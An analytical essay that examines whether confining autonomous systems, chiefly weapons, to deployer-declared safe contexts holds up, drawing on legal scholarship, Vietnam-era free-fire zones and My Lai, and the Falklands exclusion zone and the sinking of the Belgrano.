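# Whether limiting autonomous action to declared safe contexts holds when deployers draw the boundaries

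## What a declared context is, and the argument for relying on it

Bounded permission means letting a machine or program act without human approval, but only inside a context that someone has declared safe for it. Armed forces apply it to weapons, vehicle companies to driverless cars, and software companies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The context may be an empty stretch of sea, a mapped district of a city, or a sandbox, which is an isolated part of a computer from which a program cannot reach anything important. The argument for this approach is that developers don't have to build a system that behaves well everywhere if they can keep it somewhere its mistakes do little damage. However, the party that wants to use the system often sets the boundary, and can change it later.

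An imaginary gun, somewhat like the ones South Korea has developed for its northern border, stands on a post overlooking two parallel fences 200 metres apart. A camera and a motion sensor feed a computer, which may fire the gun without human approval, but only at targets between the fences. The army that installed it has cleared the ground, put up warning signs and told nearby farmers to stay out. Nobody has a reason to be in the strip, so the harm from a mistake should be limited to something like the death of a stray cow.

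The army decides where the strip ends. It chose the ground, built the fences and typed the firing limits into the computer. Next year it may conclude that smugglers gather just beyond the outer fence, and set the limits 100 metres further out. Or it may keep the limits and change what happens inside them, so that a gun that used to play a spoken warning before firing now fires at once. Either way, the same gun does more on its own than it did before.

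Autonomous action is action that a system takes without a human approving that particular act. The deployer is the party that uses the system and decides where, when and for what purpose. Here the deployer is an army, but elsewhere it could be a vehicle operator or a company running an AI agent. The declared context is the set of conditions (place, time, type of target or task) under which the system may act autonomously, and the boundary is the limit of that context. Widening is any change that permits more autonomous action. Moving the gun's limits outward is widening, and so is dropping the spoken warning, even though that doesn't change any line on the map.

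None of this requires a machine to have free will. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), points out that philosophers associate the word "autonomy" with free will, while roboticists mean only that a human has delegated a decision to a machine and programmed it in advance. The US Department of Defense uses the word in the roboticists' sense. Its 2012 definition, quoted in *Out of the Loop*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), covers weapon systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sparrow (2016), a philosopher who favours a ban, adds a condition in *Robots and respect*. He thinks the interesting weapons are those complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly.

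That uncertainty is why the context matters so much. A soldier with a rifle picks a target, but the deployer of an autonomous gun does not, because the surroundings set the gun off. The core problem, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, is that the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, or the exact time and place at which the weapon will apply force. The user does choose the context, so much of the judgement that used to go into choosing a target has to go into choosing the context, and has to happen earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this and think it harmless. They argue that humans still make the judgements the law requires, but make them when they program the system and when a commander orders it out.

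### Kinds of boundary

Boundaries differ in what they limit. Limits on place are the easiest to picture and the easiest for an outsider to check. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that if a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers, it must at least be possible to restrict it geographically, either through its own maximum range and endurance or through limits an operator programs in beforehand. They add, more tentatively, that it should also be possible to limit when the weapon operates, since few areas stay completely free of civilians. The fenced strip, for example, may be empty all winter but have people in it every spring, looking for lost animals.

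Other boundaries limit the type of target. Wherever the ship is, the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can fire automatically at incoming objects whose speed, altitude and other properties match values that the crew has set. A fishing boat is protected because it does not move like a missile. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a limit on the task, such as allowing it to draft a payment but not send it. These limits are in settings and code that people outside the deployer's organisation can seldom see, which affects who notices when they change.

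A deployer can find a safe context, as with the empty desert, or create one, as with the fenced strip that an army told people to leave. The controls that Boulanin and colleagues propose include using a weapon only where no civilians are present, or excluding civilians for the duration of the operation. When emptiness depends on an instruction, the declaration is partly a claim that the instruction reached everyone and that everyone was able to obey it.

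An order, software or a physical barrier may enforce the line. Rules of engagement, for example, are a military command's orders on when and how its forces may use force. A geofence is a boundary on a map that a program enforces on a machine. These kinds of enforcement are not fully interchangeable. The fences in the example keep people out of the strip but don't keep bullets in, so the gun also needs a metal stop that prevents it from swinging too far round. They also differ in how hard they are to change. An officer can change an order over the radio. A technician can change a geofence in minutes, perhaps leaving an entry in a log. Moving a fence takes machinery and several days, and the neighbours can see it happening.

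Boundaries also differ in who may change them. The deployer may do so if the army holds the password to the gun's settings. The supplier has a say if the manufacturer has locked the firing arc and will unlock it only on request. An outside authority has a say if the strip runs along a frontier and both countries must agree to any change. With driverless cars, where engineers call the declared context an operational design domain, all three may be involved at once. Weapons are simpler, and the deployer usually has more control. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the ideal system as one whose values the commander can raise or lower to suit the circumstances. If the manufacturer fixed the values during development, they say, the commander must judge whether the weapon will perform lawfully in the particular place it will be used. So even when the supplier locks the settings, the deployer still makes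 the largest decision, which is where to put the gun.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of bounded permission rarely set their argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. In some contexts, autonomous action does little harm even when the system errs.
2. People can describe those contexts by conditions that they are able to check.
3. The context that the deployer declares really meets the conditions, and goes on meeting them.
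4. The deployer confines autonomous action to that context.
5. The boundary, and the rules inside it, change only on evidence as good as the evidence that justified the first permission.

If all five hold, the permission stays bounded.

Premise 5 allows the deployer to widen a bounded context, which is sensible because machines improve and people learn more about them. But the grounds for widening it must be at least as strong as those for the original permission. Suppose the army switched the gun on only after watching the strip for six months and seeing nobody enter it. Before extending the limits by 100 metres, it should watch the new ground for about as long. A year without accidents in the old strip would not be a substitute, because it provides evidence about the gun and that strip, but very little about who walks beyond the outer fence.

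Premises 4 and 5 should be kept separate, because a deployer can respect the boundary perfectly and still let it drift. An army that always redraws the line before it fires will never fire outside it. An inspector who checked each shot only against the limits in force that day would find full compliance, even if the strip had doubled in width.

### The case for restricted domains

The strongest support for premises 1 and 2 comes from the law of war. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought they could never tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this objection confuses whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. They compare autonomous weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were inaccurate, and firing them towards cities was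 plainly unlawful. But Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was not an unlawful weapon.

They then apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They argue that even a system that cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier is lawful where there are no civilians to hit, as in an attack on a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or an attack by warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. A weapon meant for cities, however, would need sensors and software good enough to tell civilians from soldiers, and without them it would be unlawful from the start.

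This is a good argument because it requires so little of the machine. Engineers have struggled for decades to make weapons that can tell military targets from civilian ones, and this approach replaces that problem with choosing where the weapon may operate. But safety then depends entirely on there being no civilians in the chosen area. If a merchant ship strays into that piece of ocean, a weapon that cannot tell it from a destroyer has no other way to avoid attacking it.

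Arkin's version relies more on the machine's abilities and less on the setting. He has long argued that robots might one day obey international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and it does not get angry or frightened. But he claims this only for limited settings. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* borrows the phrase "bounded morality" from writers on machine ethics and glosses it as "narrow, highly situation-specific conditions". In such conditions, he argues, a robot can outperform soldiers without having a person's full moral faculties. Arkin (2015) gives examples of missions that would qualify, such as room clearing, work against snipers, and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.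 He would limit the weapons to intense wars between states, keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where soldiers meet civilians constantly, and send them in alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. In another text, published by The World (2013), he reserves them for "total war scenarios" and concedes that many of the wars then under way did not fit that description.

Of the contexts on Arkin's list, a perimeter in the demilitarised zone is much like the fenced strip, but a room is not, because people live in rooms and soldiers clear them in towns. In room clearing, the narrowness of the task bounds the robot's morality, and safety depends on the robot doing the task well. The case for room clearing therefore gives hardly any support to premise 1, which is about contexts where mistakes do little harm. It supports a different claim, that a robot will make few mistakes if its task is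 narrow enough. That may turn out to be true, but Arkin regards it as a matter for long research and supports a moratorium on deploying such weapons in the meantime.

Sparrow's agreement carries particular weight because he is on the other side of the debate. He thinks Arkin badly underestimates how hard it is for a machine to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. The machine must distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and in some countries civilians carry rifles too. But he concedes that the problem is much smaller in restricted domains. Anti-submarine weapons operate where there are few civilians. Aircraft in combat, artillery and air-defence systems are relatively easy to tell from civilian objects, and tanks have distinctive outlines and heat signatures. He accepts that confining a weapon to what soldiers call a "kill box", a carefully delineated area of attack, might greatly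 reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. He even allows that a machine might do better there than a person, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

His concession has a limit that matters for premise 1, because an area with no civilians in it may still contain people whom the law protects. Soldiers who have surrendered, or who are too badly wounded to fight, are also illegitimate targets, and a boundary does not make them easier to recognise. One of Sparrow's examples is a warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat. It threatens nobody, but on radar it may look just like a ship that does. Similarly, the gun in the strip may unlawfully kill a wounded man lying between the fences, even though no civilian is in danger and the boundary is in the right place.

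Sparrow's own argument for a ban is that handing the killing over to a machine fails to show respect for the humanity of the enemy, and a well-drawn boundary would not answer that. But on the narrower question of whether safe contexts exist, a critic and several defenders roughly agree. The argument for relying on safe contexts also remains current in legal scholarship. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) faults critics for overlooking how armed forces are developing and deploying these weapons. Premises 1 and 2 look sound for at least some places and targets, if "little harm" refers mainly to harm to civilians.

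### From the machine to the deployer

Premises 1 and 2 concern the world and the machine, so testing them will give the same results whoever owns the gun. Engineers can fire the gun at dummies, measure how far its bullets carry, and count how often the computer mistakes a cow for a man. Surveyors can map the strip.

Premises 3 to 5 concern what the deployer does, so testing the gun gives no evidence about them. Premise 4 says that the deployer keeps autonomous action inside the boundary, and premise 5 says that it widens the boundary only on good evidence. Premise 3 also depends on the deployer, because it concerns a declaration. Someone has to check that a strip of ground is empty before declaring it so, and has to keep checking because people who live nearby may enter it later. Schmitt and Thurnher write that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the system, the greater the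 risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable it becomes to use the system at all. They give the example of a weapon whose settings rest on a study of the daily habits of people in the target area. Those settings may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study of autonomous weapons under humanitarian and human rights law, concludes that humans must bound every attack in space and time, tightly enough that they can recognise a change in circumstances and adjust.

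The defenders offer less support for premises 4 and 5. Schmitt and Thurnher write that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will attack only targets that meet criteria set beforehand, inside an area of operations that human operators set. This is premise 4 stated as a forecast, and it may well be correct, since no army wants a weapon that leaves its assigned area. On premise 5, they say that policy restrictions will evolve "in lock step" with the capabilities of the weapons. But those capabilities include speed, range and endurance, which a weapon can gain without becoming any better at recognising a civilian. The phrase supports premise 5 only on a generous reading, in which the boundary expands no faster than the evidence of safety allows. They also expect the United States to give up its practice of keeping a human in each lethal decision, citing personnel shortages, enemy jamming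 and the pace of combat. These are serious military reasons, but none of them is evidence that a context is safe.

Existing legal checks also apply mostly to the machine. States review the lawfulness of new weapons before using them, and Schmitt and Thurnher explain that this review considers a weapon's intended use and generally leaves out questions that depend on circumstances. A significant modification to the weapon requires a new review, but moving the gun's limits 100 metres outward would probably not count as significant. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war that the United States has not joined, must also review new methods of warfare. These include tactics, so the requirement might cover some ways of widening the limits.

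### The deployer as judge of its own case

The objection to the whole scheme is that the deployer judges the three premises that concern its own conduct. The army decides whether the strip is empty, whether the gun stayed within its limits, and whether the record justifies a wider strip. It also keeps the record. Suppose the gun kills a man between the fences one night. The army must classify him, probably as either "intruder" or "accident". If it chooses "intruder", the death becomes evidence that intruders use the strip, that the gun works, and perhaps that a second gun would be useful, whereas "accident" would make the death evidence against the army's own declaration. Even if nobody lies, the record will be skewed if doubtful cases tend to be classified the same way, and a deployer that gains from autonomous action has some reason to let that happen. The farmers, who would be harmed by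 a mistake, have no part in the classification.

The first part of the defenders' reply is that the deployer knows the context best. The army has patrols on the ground, aircraft overhead and reports from the villages, while an outside authority would have a map and whatever the army chose to tell it. Schmitt and Thurnher expect a commander to understand the weapon's range, the effects of its warheads and the values its programmers have built into it, and to weigh all of that against the place in question. They add that if intelligence reports showed displaced civilians moving into an area, operators might remotely adjust an advanced system already on its mission. Critics of self-policing tend to overlook this advantage. A deployer with the power to redraw a boundary can also tighten it, and a committee in another city could not do so within minutes.

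Still, a deployer who knows an area well might not judge it fairly, and one who can tighten the limits can also loosen them. Schmitt and Thurnher, for example, write that a commander may accept more doubt about a target on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. They describe the law correctly, and this is reasonable under it. But it means the rules inside the boundary are loosest when the fighting is heaviest, which is also when the deployer has the least time to check whether the area is still empty.

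The other part of the reply is that the deployer answers for the result. Arkin insists that a human must always bear responsibility for the use of such a system. In the chapter for UNODA, he assigns part of that responsibility to commanders, who must define the mission for a robot as they would for a soldier. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mix commits a war crime. So does a superior who ordered the attack, knew of it beforehand and failed to stop it, or learned of it afterwards and failed to act against those responsible. The engineers who built the weapon are not liable unless they designed it for committing crimes. On this view, the people who set the context are rightly blamed if they set it badly.

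This kind of liability probably does restrain the worst abuses. An officer who knew that a school path crossed the strip, and switched the gun on anyway, could be tried, and not only by the officer's own army, as the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda showed. But Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the legal test is whether the commander's decision was reasonable given what the commander could know at the time, not how it turned out. In their example, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, and it unpredictably kills fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule of proportionality, as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. A commander who declares a strip empty in good faith, based on an outdated survey, may have a similar defence, though the survey's age would weaken the claim to have acted reasonably.

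The law they describe also does little to limit gradual widening. A court can examine an attack or the order that sent the weapon out, but it would have more trouble with a boundary that five successive commanders had each moved by 20 metres, each with a plausible reason and a report on file. Arkin lists mission creep, the gradual growth of a task beyond its original purpose, among the objections to autonomous weapons. He says he believes there are good answers to it and refers the reader to his earlier writings.

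## Declaring an area empty: free-fire zones in Vietnam

Premise 3, that a declared context meets its conditions and keeps meeting them, was tested for years in South Vietnam. From the mid-1960s, the South Vietnamese government and its American allies marked out areas of countryside where troops, aircraft and artillery could fire without outside approval for each attack. An official approved each area once, usually because it was supposed to hold no civilians. This permission had the same structure as permission for autonomous action in a declared context, although people still chose the targets and aimed the weapons.

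US field manuals define a free-fire area as one into which any weapon may fire "without additional coordination with the establishing headquarters". Under this definition, an artillery battery need not radio for clearance, but the law still limits whom it may hit. Many soldiers took the term to mean "if it moves, it is VC" (Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas), as quoted in Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a page on a veterans' website. The page rejects this as a misrepresentation of the rules, but its own first sentence describes a free-fire zone as cleared of civilians, with "any remaining people assumed to be hostile forces". Since even a defence of the rules includes this presumption in its definition, it is not surprising that riflemen made it too.

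### From request to declaration

Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US command that General William Westmoreland led until 1968, set out the procedure in numbered directives. The Department of the Army (1970) reproduced the directives as exhibits to its inquiry into the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American infantry killed hundreds of villagers.

The directives specify who approves each zone but not who proposes it. A standing order of the 11th Brigade, whose soldiers carried out the massacre, suggests that requests usually came from the unit that wanted to fire there, though this is only probable. *RDAR Vol I*, the main volume of the inquiry's report, records that the brigade coordinated free-fire areas with the American adviser in the province or district and with his Vietnamese counterpart, the province or district chief. The brigade could also negotiate a temporary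 area for a single operation.

The next step was approval by the province chief, a South Vietnamese official who was often an army officer. Directive 95-4, of June 1966, defined a "specified strike zone" as an area that the province chief had approved, where strikes could go ahead "without additional political clearance". Under the 11th Brigade's order, the province or district chief also set any restrictions on firing into the area.

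Directive 525-3, of October 1966, told commanders to warn inhabitants of coming air strikes or operations by leaflet and broadcast "whenever possible", with due regard to the security and success of the mission. It added that the blame for military action in the area should be shifted to the Viet Cong. Directive 95-4 was stricter when an air attack on a village was not part of a ground operation, requiring that the inhabitants receive a warning and enough time to leave. In many places troops moved the inhabitants to camps in government territory.

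Under MACV's artillery directive 525-18 of January 1968, declaring an area a specified strike zone loosened the rules for shelling it. Before a unit could shell a village where noncombatants lived, the province or district chief had to approve the mission, and an observer had to control the fire. The unit also had to warn the village, even if someone was shooting from it, unless the attack supported troops moving through the area and a warning would jeopardise their mission. In uninhabited country outside a zone, a unit could fire on enemy troops in contact, or on anything an observer had clearly identified as hostile, but it needed a Vietnamese official's approval to fire unobserved at other targets. Inside a specified strike zone, it could fire unobserved at "all targets and target areas".

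Firing unobserved matters more than the missing signature. An observer who sees a woman with a hoe can call off the guns, but without one her only protection is the accuracy of the declaration. Westmoreland had his staff republish the rules on firepower every few months, because officers went home and their replacements did not know them. The artillery directive, 525-18, required no similar routine for checking that a zone was still empty, and it set no date on which a zone would lapse.

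### Villages inside the line

Commanders could include some inhabited villages in free-fire zones without breaking the rules. Directive 525-3, on minimising civilian casualties, required them to draw zones so as "to exclude populated areas except those in accepted VC bases". It did not define an accepted base or specify who had to accept it. The villages most likely to qualify were those that the Viet Cong had held longest, and thousands of farming families lived in such places.

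The inquiry, under Lieutenant General William Peers, cited this directive as evidence of MACV's care for civilians, but left out the exception when it quoted the instruction to exclude populated areas. The journalist Gareth Porter pointed out the omission in *The Untold Story of My Lai* (The Nation, 2018). He is right about the wording, since the inquiry's own volume of exhibits contains the whole sentence. He also argues that the policy was to treat civilians in long-held Viet Cong areas as enemy combatants, and that Peers suppressed the clause to protect Westmoreland, whose support Peers needed for a better command. The evidence for that motive is thin, since it is mainly a telephone interview with one of the inquiry's lawyers nearly forty years later.

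His reading of the policy is also an inference. The clause governs where a zone may lie and does not permit soldiers to shoot the people in it. Another directive, 525-9 of April 1967, warned that people who had lived under Viet Cong control were "not necessarily hostile" and might not have chosen it. The distinction between a zone and its people is clear enough to a rifleman who can see them, but it makes little practical difference to a gun crew firing at a grid reference from several miles away, because the crew cannot shell a village marked as a target area and spare the people in it.

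### Why people stayed

American operations left villagers with three choices, according to the Charlie Company site. They could stay on their land and risk living in a free-fire zone, join the Viet Cong, or move to government territory and become refugees. Rice farmers who moved gave up their crops, houses and family graves to live in a camp. Some left and later returned to their fields.

Others had no real choice. Lewis Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, explains in *Free Fire Zones* that some peasants could not read the leaflets that warned them, and that hurried evacuations left many people behind. MACV acknowledged in Directive 525-3 that the "hapless rice farmer" lived under one side or the other because of forces he could not control.

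But in 1967, Porter reports in The Nation, Westmoreland sorted the population by colour when he spoke to Tiger Force, a reconnaissance platoon operating in Quang Ngai province. People in the relocation camps were green, meaning safe, and the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army were red. Anyone else still in the countryside was "pink", a communist sympathiser. Westmoreland said these people "were not supposed to be there".

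After the declaration, soldiers could take a person's presence in the area as a sign of which side he was on. A farmer hoeing his field the next day had now ignored an order to leave, although nothing about him had changed. Guards on a closed border strip reason in much the same way about anyone who enters it, but that person had not been living there a week earlier, as the farmer had.

Staying behind after a warning to leave is some evidence of hostility, but most of those who stay may still be civilians. Imagine a village of 1,000 people, 50 of them guerrillas. Leaflets tell everyone to leave, 700 of the 950 civilians go, and every guerrilla stays. Guerrillas now make up 50 of the remaining 300 people, or about 17 per cent, up from 5 per cent, so five out of six people in the "cleared" village are civilians. For guerrillas to make up nine-tenths of those who remain, all but about five of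 the 950 civilians would have to leave. Guerrillas can read the leaflets too, and are usually fitter than elderly villagers. If half of them leave along with the 700 civilians, guerrillas make up only 9 per cent of those who remain.

In Vietnam, the deployer often did not know the context best, despite what defenders of bounded permission argue, because commanders most wanted to declare free-fire zones in areas their allies did not control. The Viet Cong had held Son My, the village that included My Lai, since 1964, and no government administrator lived there. Local officials still treated it as a free-fire zone for artillery and put no restriction on targets. The district chief had the final say over each bombardment, but only to make sure that South Vietnamese troops were at a safe distance. The officials knew that civilians remained in Son My, but believed these people had chosen to accept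 the risk.

### Counting the dead

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed 504 people in the My Lai and My Khe hamlets of Son My, most of them women, children and old men, according to Porter. The task force responsible reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. In its log, it separately recorded ten or eleven women and children as killed by artillery and gunships. Two days later, a South Vietnamese field worker reported 427 dead, including both civilians and guerrillas. Lieutenant Colonel William Guinn, an American adviser in the province, read a translation of that report. He later testified that he had not believed it, but that even if it were true, he would not have considered the killings a war crime "because that was a free fire zone out there".

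The officer's answer matters more for premise 3 than the massacre does. No directive permitted infantry to round up and shoot villagers, and the killing would have been a crime inside or outside a zone. But the declaration gave an official who might have raised the alarm a reason not to. It also made it easy to count the dead as enemies, as the army with the fenced strip could do with a man shot between the fences. Later investigators have little evidence to correct such a record. According to a note in Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, the Peers inquiry based its casualty figures for the hamlet it called My Lai (4) solely on statements and testimony.

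Free-fire zones were more central to the killings by the Tiger Force platoon. The reporters Michael Sallah and Mitch Weiss found that the platoon had gone on at least 19 killing sprees against civilians in specified strike zones, according to Common Dreams (2008). Its commanders told Army investigators that a free-fire zone gave them the right to "kill anything that moved". The Toledo Blade's *Free fire situation set stage for abuses* (2003) describes a 1967 attack in which the platoon killed six unarmed people, two of them children, in a village near Chu Lai.

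Larger figures for the war as a whole suggest how much fire fell on places where people lived, but they are much harder to tie to the zones. In August 1967 Jonathan Schell, a reporter for *The New Yorker*, flew over Quang Ngai in the small planes of the officers who directed air strikes and estimated how many houses still stood. He concluded that about 70 per cent of the province's villages had been destroyed, but he could not show who had been in the houses or whether anyone had declared the ground a zone. A Senate subcommittee on refugees later estimated that South Vietnam had about 1.4 million civilian casualties, including more than 400,000 deaths. That total covers the whole war and includes people whom the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese killed.

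### How the rules changed

The rules on firepower were loosened as well as tightened. In November 1962, MACV allowed armed helicopters to fire only in defence, and never first. According to an American military history of the rules, completed by the U.S. Air Force in 1966, the commander for the Pacific then pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already authorised escorts to open fire on clearly identified targets that threatened them. In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs confirmed that helicopters could engage identified Viet Cong who seemed to be a threat, and said they had never intended the stricter reading. This widened the permission to fire without changing any map. The reason was the safety of the aircraft, and the crews had not become any better at telling guerrillas from farmers.

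In 1967, MACV officially replaced "free fire zone" with "specified strike zone", a term Directive 95-4 had already used the year before. The permission stayed much the same. The 11th Brigade's standing order still referred to free-fire areas, and so did Guinn when he testified.

Other changes were real restrictions, at least on paper. After hostile press coverage, Simons writes, the Pentagon added rules to the pocket cards that US commanders carried. Troops could not bomb a village without warning, even if they had taken fire from it. They could attack a village known to be communist only after warning its inhabitants. They could declare a village a free-fire zone only after its civilians had gone. This last rule bears directly on premise 3 because it required the area to be empty before the declaration, whereas 525-3 had allowed an exception.

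Mark Martins, an Army lawyer whose article Simons cites, judged the rules "radically ineffective", and soldiers often ignored them. During the Tet offensive of early 1968, when communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country, MACV temporarily changed its artillery directive to let some commanders in the northern provinces attack inhabited areas with whatever weapons they thought most suitable. MACV still told them to protect civilians, but it had relaxed the controls when fighters and civilians were most mixed together.

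### The case for the rules

Defenders of the zones say that the rules were too strict to be called permission for a massacre, and that critics have confused the rules with violations of them. According to the Charlie Company site, a free-fire zone removed only the need for Vietnamese political clearance, and the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement still applied. A companion page, Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement*, adds that each zone needed prior approval from South Vietnamese authorities. It also lists a rule that troops had to order fleeing enemy soldiers to halt before firing, and then aim only to wound. Senator Barry Goldwater found the restrictions so severe that he had them printed in the Congressional Record as a complaint.

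The inquiry's findings support much of this. It judged MACV's directives adequate and blamed poor leadership in applying them. The historian Guenter Lewy argued similarly in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that the rules were largely lawful and that commanders had failed to enforce them. Almost all the killing at My Lai violated a regulation that the 11th Brigade itself had issued early in 1968. The regulation required soldiers to identify an enemy by a uniform, equipment or weapon before firing, and reminded commanders that people who ran away might be frightened, innocent civilians.

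Tiger Force was breaking rules too. According to the Toledo Blade, troops in a free-fire zone could open fire without approval only if they had come under attack and their targets were military. Neither condition held in the case of the six people near Chu Lai. On this evidence, the defenders are right that the worst killings by infantry broke the rules.

The defence is weaker for artillery and bombing. An order to look for a uniform or a weapon protects people only if somebody looks, and Directive 525-18 let gunners fire into a zone without an observer, even if nobody there had attacked first. A battery could follow the directive, shell a target area on the map, and kill a family whose presence nobody had noticed. This would not have breached MACV's firing rules, because the mistake was in the declaration, made perhaps a year earlier. The laws of war still applied to the gunners, as the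 defenders say, but the procedure had removed the step at which the gunners could have applied those laws.

### The later legal answer

Simons raises two legal objections to the zones. First, the zones rested on the presumption that anyone who stayed after civilians were told to leave could be attacked, but an army cannot shift its duty to spare civilians onto the civilians themselves. Second, the warning was treated as a substitute for distinguishing between targets, which the law requires with or without a warning.

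Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, deals with both. Under Article 50, an armed force must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt, and a population remains civilian even if there are some fighters among it. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and refusing to leave home does not count as taking part. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, but it does not authorise attacks on civilians, so a farmer who is still working his field the day after the leaflets fall remains protected.

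Article 51 also forbids treating several clearly separate military targets in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single target. If a village has a bunker at one end and an ammunition store at the other, an attacker may strike each of them, subject to the other rules, but may not draw a box around both and bombard everything in between. The rule does not forbid zones in places without a concentration of civilians, such as a stretch of desert with only tanks in it or, perhaps, a valley with a few scattered farmhouses. The farmers in that valley depend on the presumption in Article 50.

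When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that this presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and for years its Defense Department denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. The department revised the manual in July 2023 and now tells those who plan and carry out attacks to presume that people are civilians unless the information available indicates otherwise.

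## An exclusion zone and an attack outside it: the Falklands, 1982

Premise 4 holds that a deployer confines autonomous action to the declared context. The Falklands War tested a similar claim in 1982. On 2 April, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claims. Britain sent a naval task force to retake them and declared an exclusion zone, an area that a state at war warns others to stay out of or risk attack. On 2 May, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, and 323 of the crew died. Although people chose the target and fired the torpedoes, the case shows that declaring a zone does not necessarily stop a party from attacking outside it.

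### A month of notices

Britain's first notice, issued on 7 April, declared a maritime exclusion zone from 12 April. The zone was a circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from the centre of the islands, an area larger than Germany. British forces might attack any Argentine warship or naval auxiliary (a ship that supplies or supports the fleet) inside it. Britain also reserved the right to take any further measures it needed for self-defence. The legal scholar Sandesh Sivakumaran reproduces this notice and the later ones in *Exclusion Zones in the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* (2016), and mentions reports that the zone was a bluff. Argentina believed that a British nuclear submarine was already in the area, and the declaration encouraged this belief while the submarine was still in Scotland.

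On 23 April Britain warned Argentina that any approach by Argentine warships, auxiliaries or military aircraft that "could amount to a threat to interfere with the mission" of the British forces would meet "the appropriate response". The warning named no area, so it applied wherever the task force went. Britain reported it to the UN Security Council the next day.

On 28 April Britain announced a total exclusion zone, which came into force on 30 April. The circle stayed the same, but Britain would now regard any ship or aircraft, military or civil, that entered without permission from the Ministry of Defence as supporting the occupation, and therefore as hostile. This loosened the limits on force without moving the boundary, like dropping the spoken warning from the gun in the fenced strip.

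The orders that governed British ships were secret. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, recalls in a passage in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano* that ministers had already agreed to change the rules of engagement to deal with the Argentine aircraft carrier, the 25 de Mayo. According to *Belgrano Papers*, a 1984 magazine investigation, those rules permitted an attack on the carrier outside the total exclusion zone from 30 April. If so, Britain was prepared to attack outside the zone even on its first day.

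HMS Conqueror, a nuclear-powered submarine, sighted the cruiser Belgrano and two escorting destroyers on 1 May and followed them. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the task force, thought the carrier to the north and the cruiser to the south were attempting a pincer attack. He also feared Conqueror would lose track of the cruiser when it crossed the shallow water of the Burdwood Bank. He asked for permission to attack the cruiser outside the zone. Ministers agreed at about 1 p.m. London time on 2 May, as Thatcher explained in *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*, and Conqueror attacked at 8 p.m. The cruiser was then 35 miles outside the zone and apparently sailing away from the British fleet, according to *Understanding the Use of Zones and the Concept of Proportionality*, an EJIL: Talk! article by a Royal Air Force lawyer.

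The new permission extended well beyond one ship. Thatcher told Parliament in a written answer in Hansard (1985), the official record of debates, that it allowed attacks on Argentine warships generally, within geographical limits that she did not disclose. Britain made no public announcement until 7 May, when it said it would regard any Argentine warship or military aircraft more than 12 nautical miles from the Argentine coast as hostile. It explained that Argentine bases were close and that hostile forces could travel long distances undetected at night or in bad weather. These concerns were serious, though the bases had been equally close on 7 April.

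Argentina responded to the British declarations on 11 May by declaring that it would consider hostile any British-flagged vessel sailing through the South Atlantic towards the area of operations. The Soviet Union protested that Britain was closing vast areas of the high seas to other countries' ships, but few other states objected to the British zones.

### A notice or a promise

Suppose the army with the gun puts up a sign saying that it may shoot anyone found between the fences. People could read the sign as a warning about where the danger is, or as a promise that the gun will not shoot anyone elsewhere. Its words support only the first reading, but a farmer who works the field next to the fenced strip will probably rely on the second.

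Most lawyers read an exclusion zone as a notice. A state at war may attack an enemy warship anywhere outside neutral waters, even if the ship is doing nothing threatening, and Sivakumaran concludes that this made the Belgrano a lawful target. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) treats the sinking as the model example of the rule. It endorses a British argument that the zone was intended only to make neutral shipping safer. That explanation suits the total exclusion zone better than the earlier zone, which applied only to Argentine naval vessels. But Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, told the House of Lords in November 1984 that the zones were meant first to stop Argentina resupplying its troops and later to help Britain retake the islands (Hansard, 1984). Neither purpose required the navy to refrain from attacking ships outside the zones.

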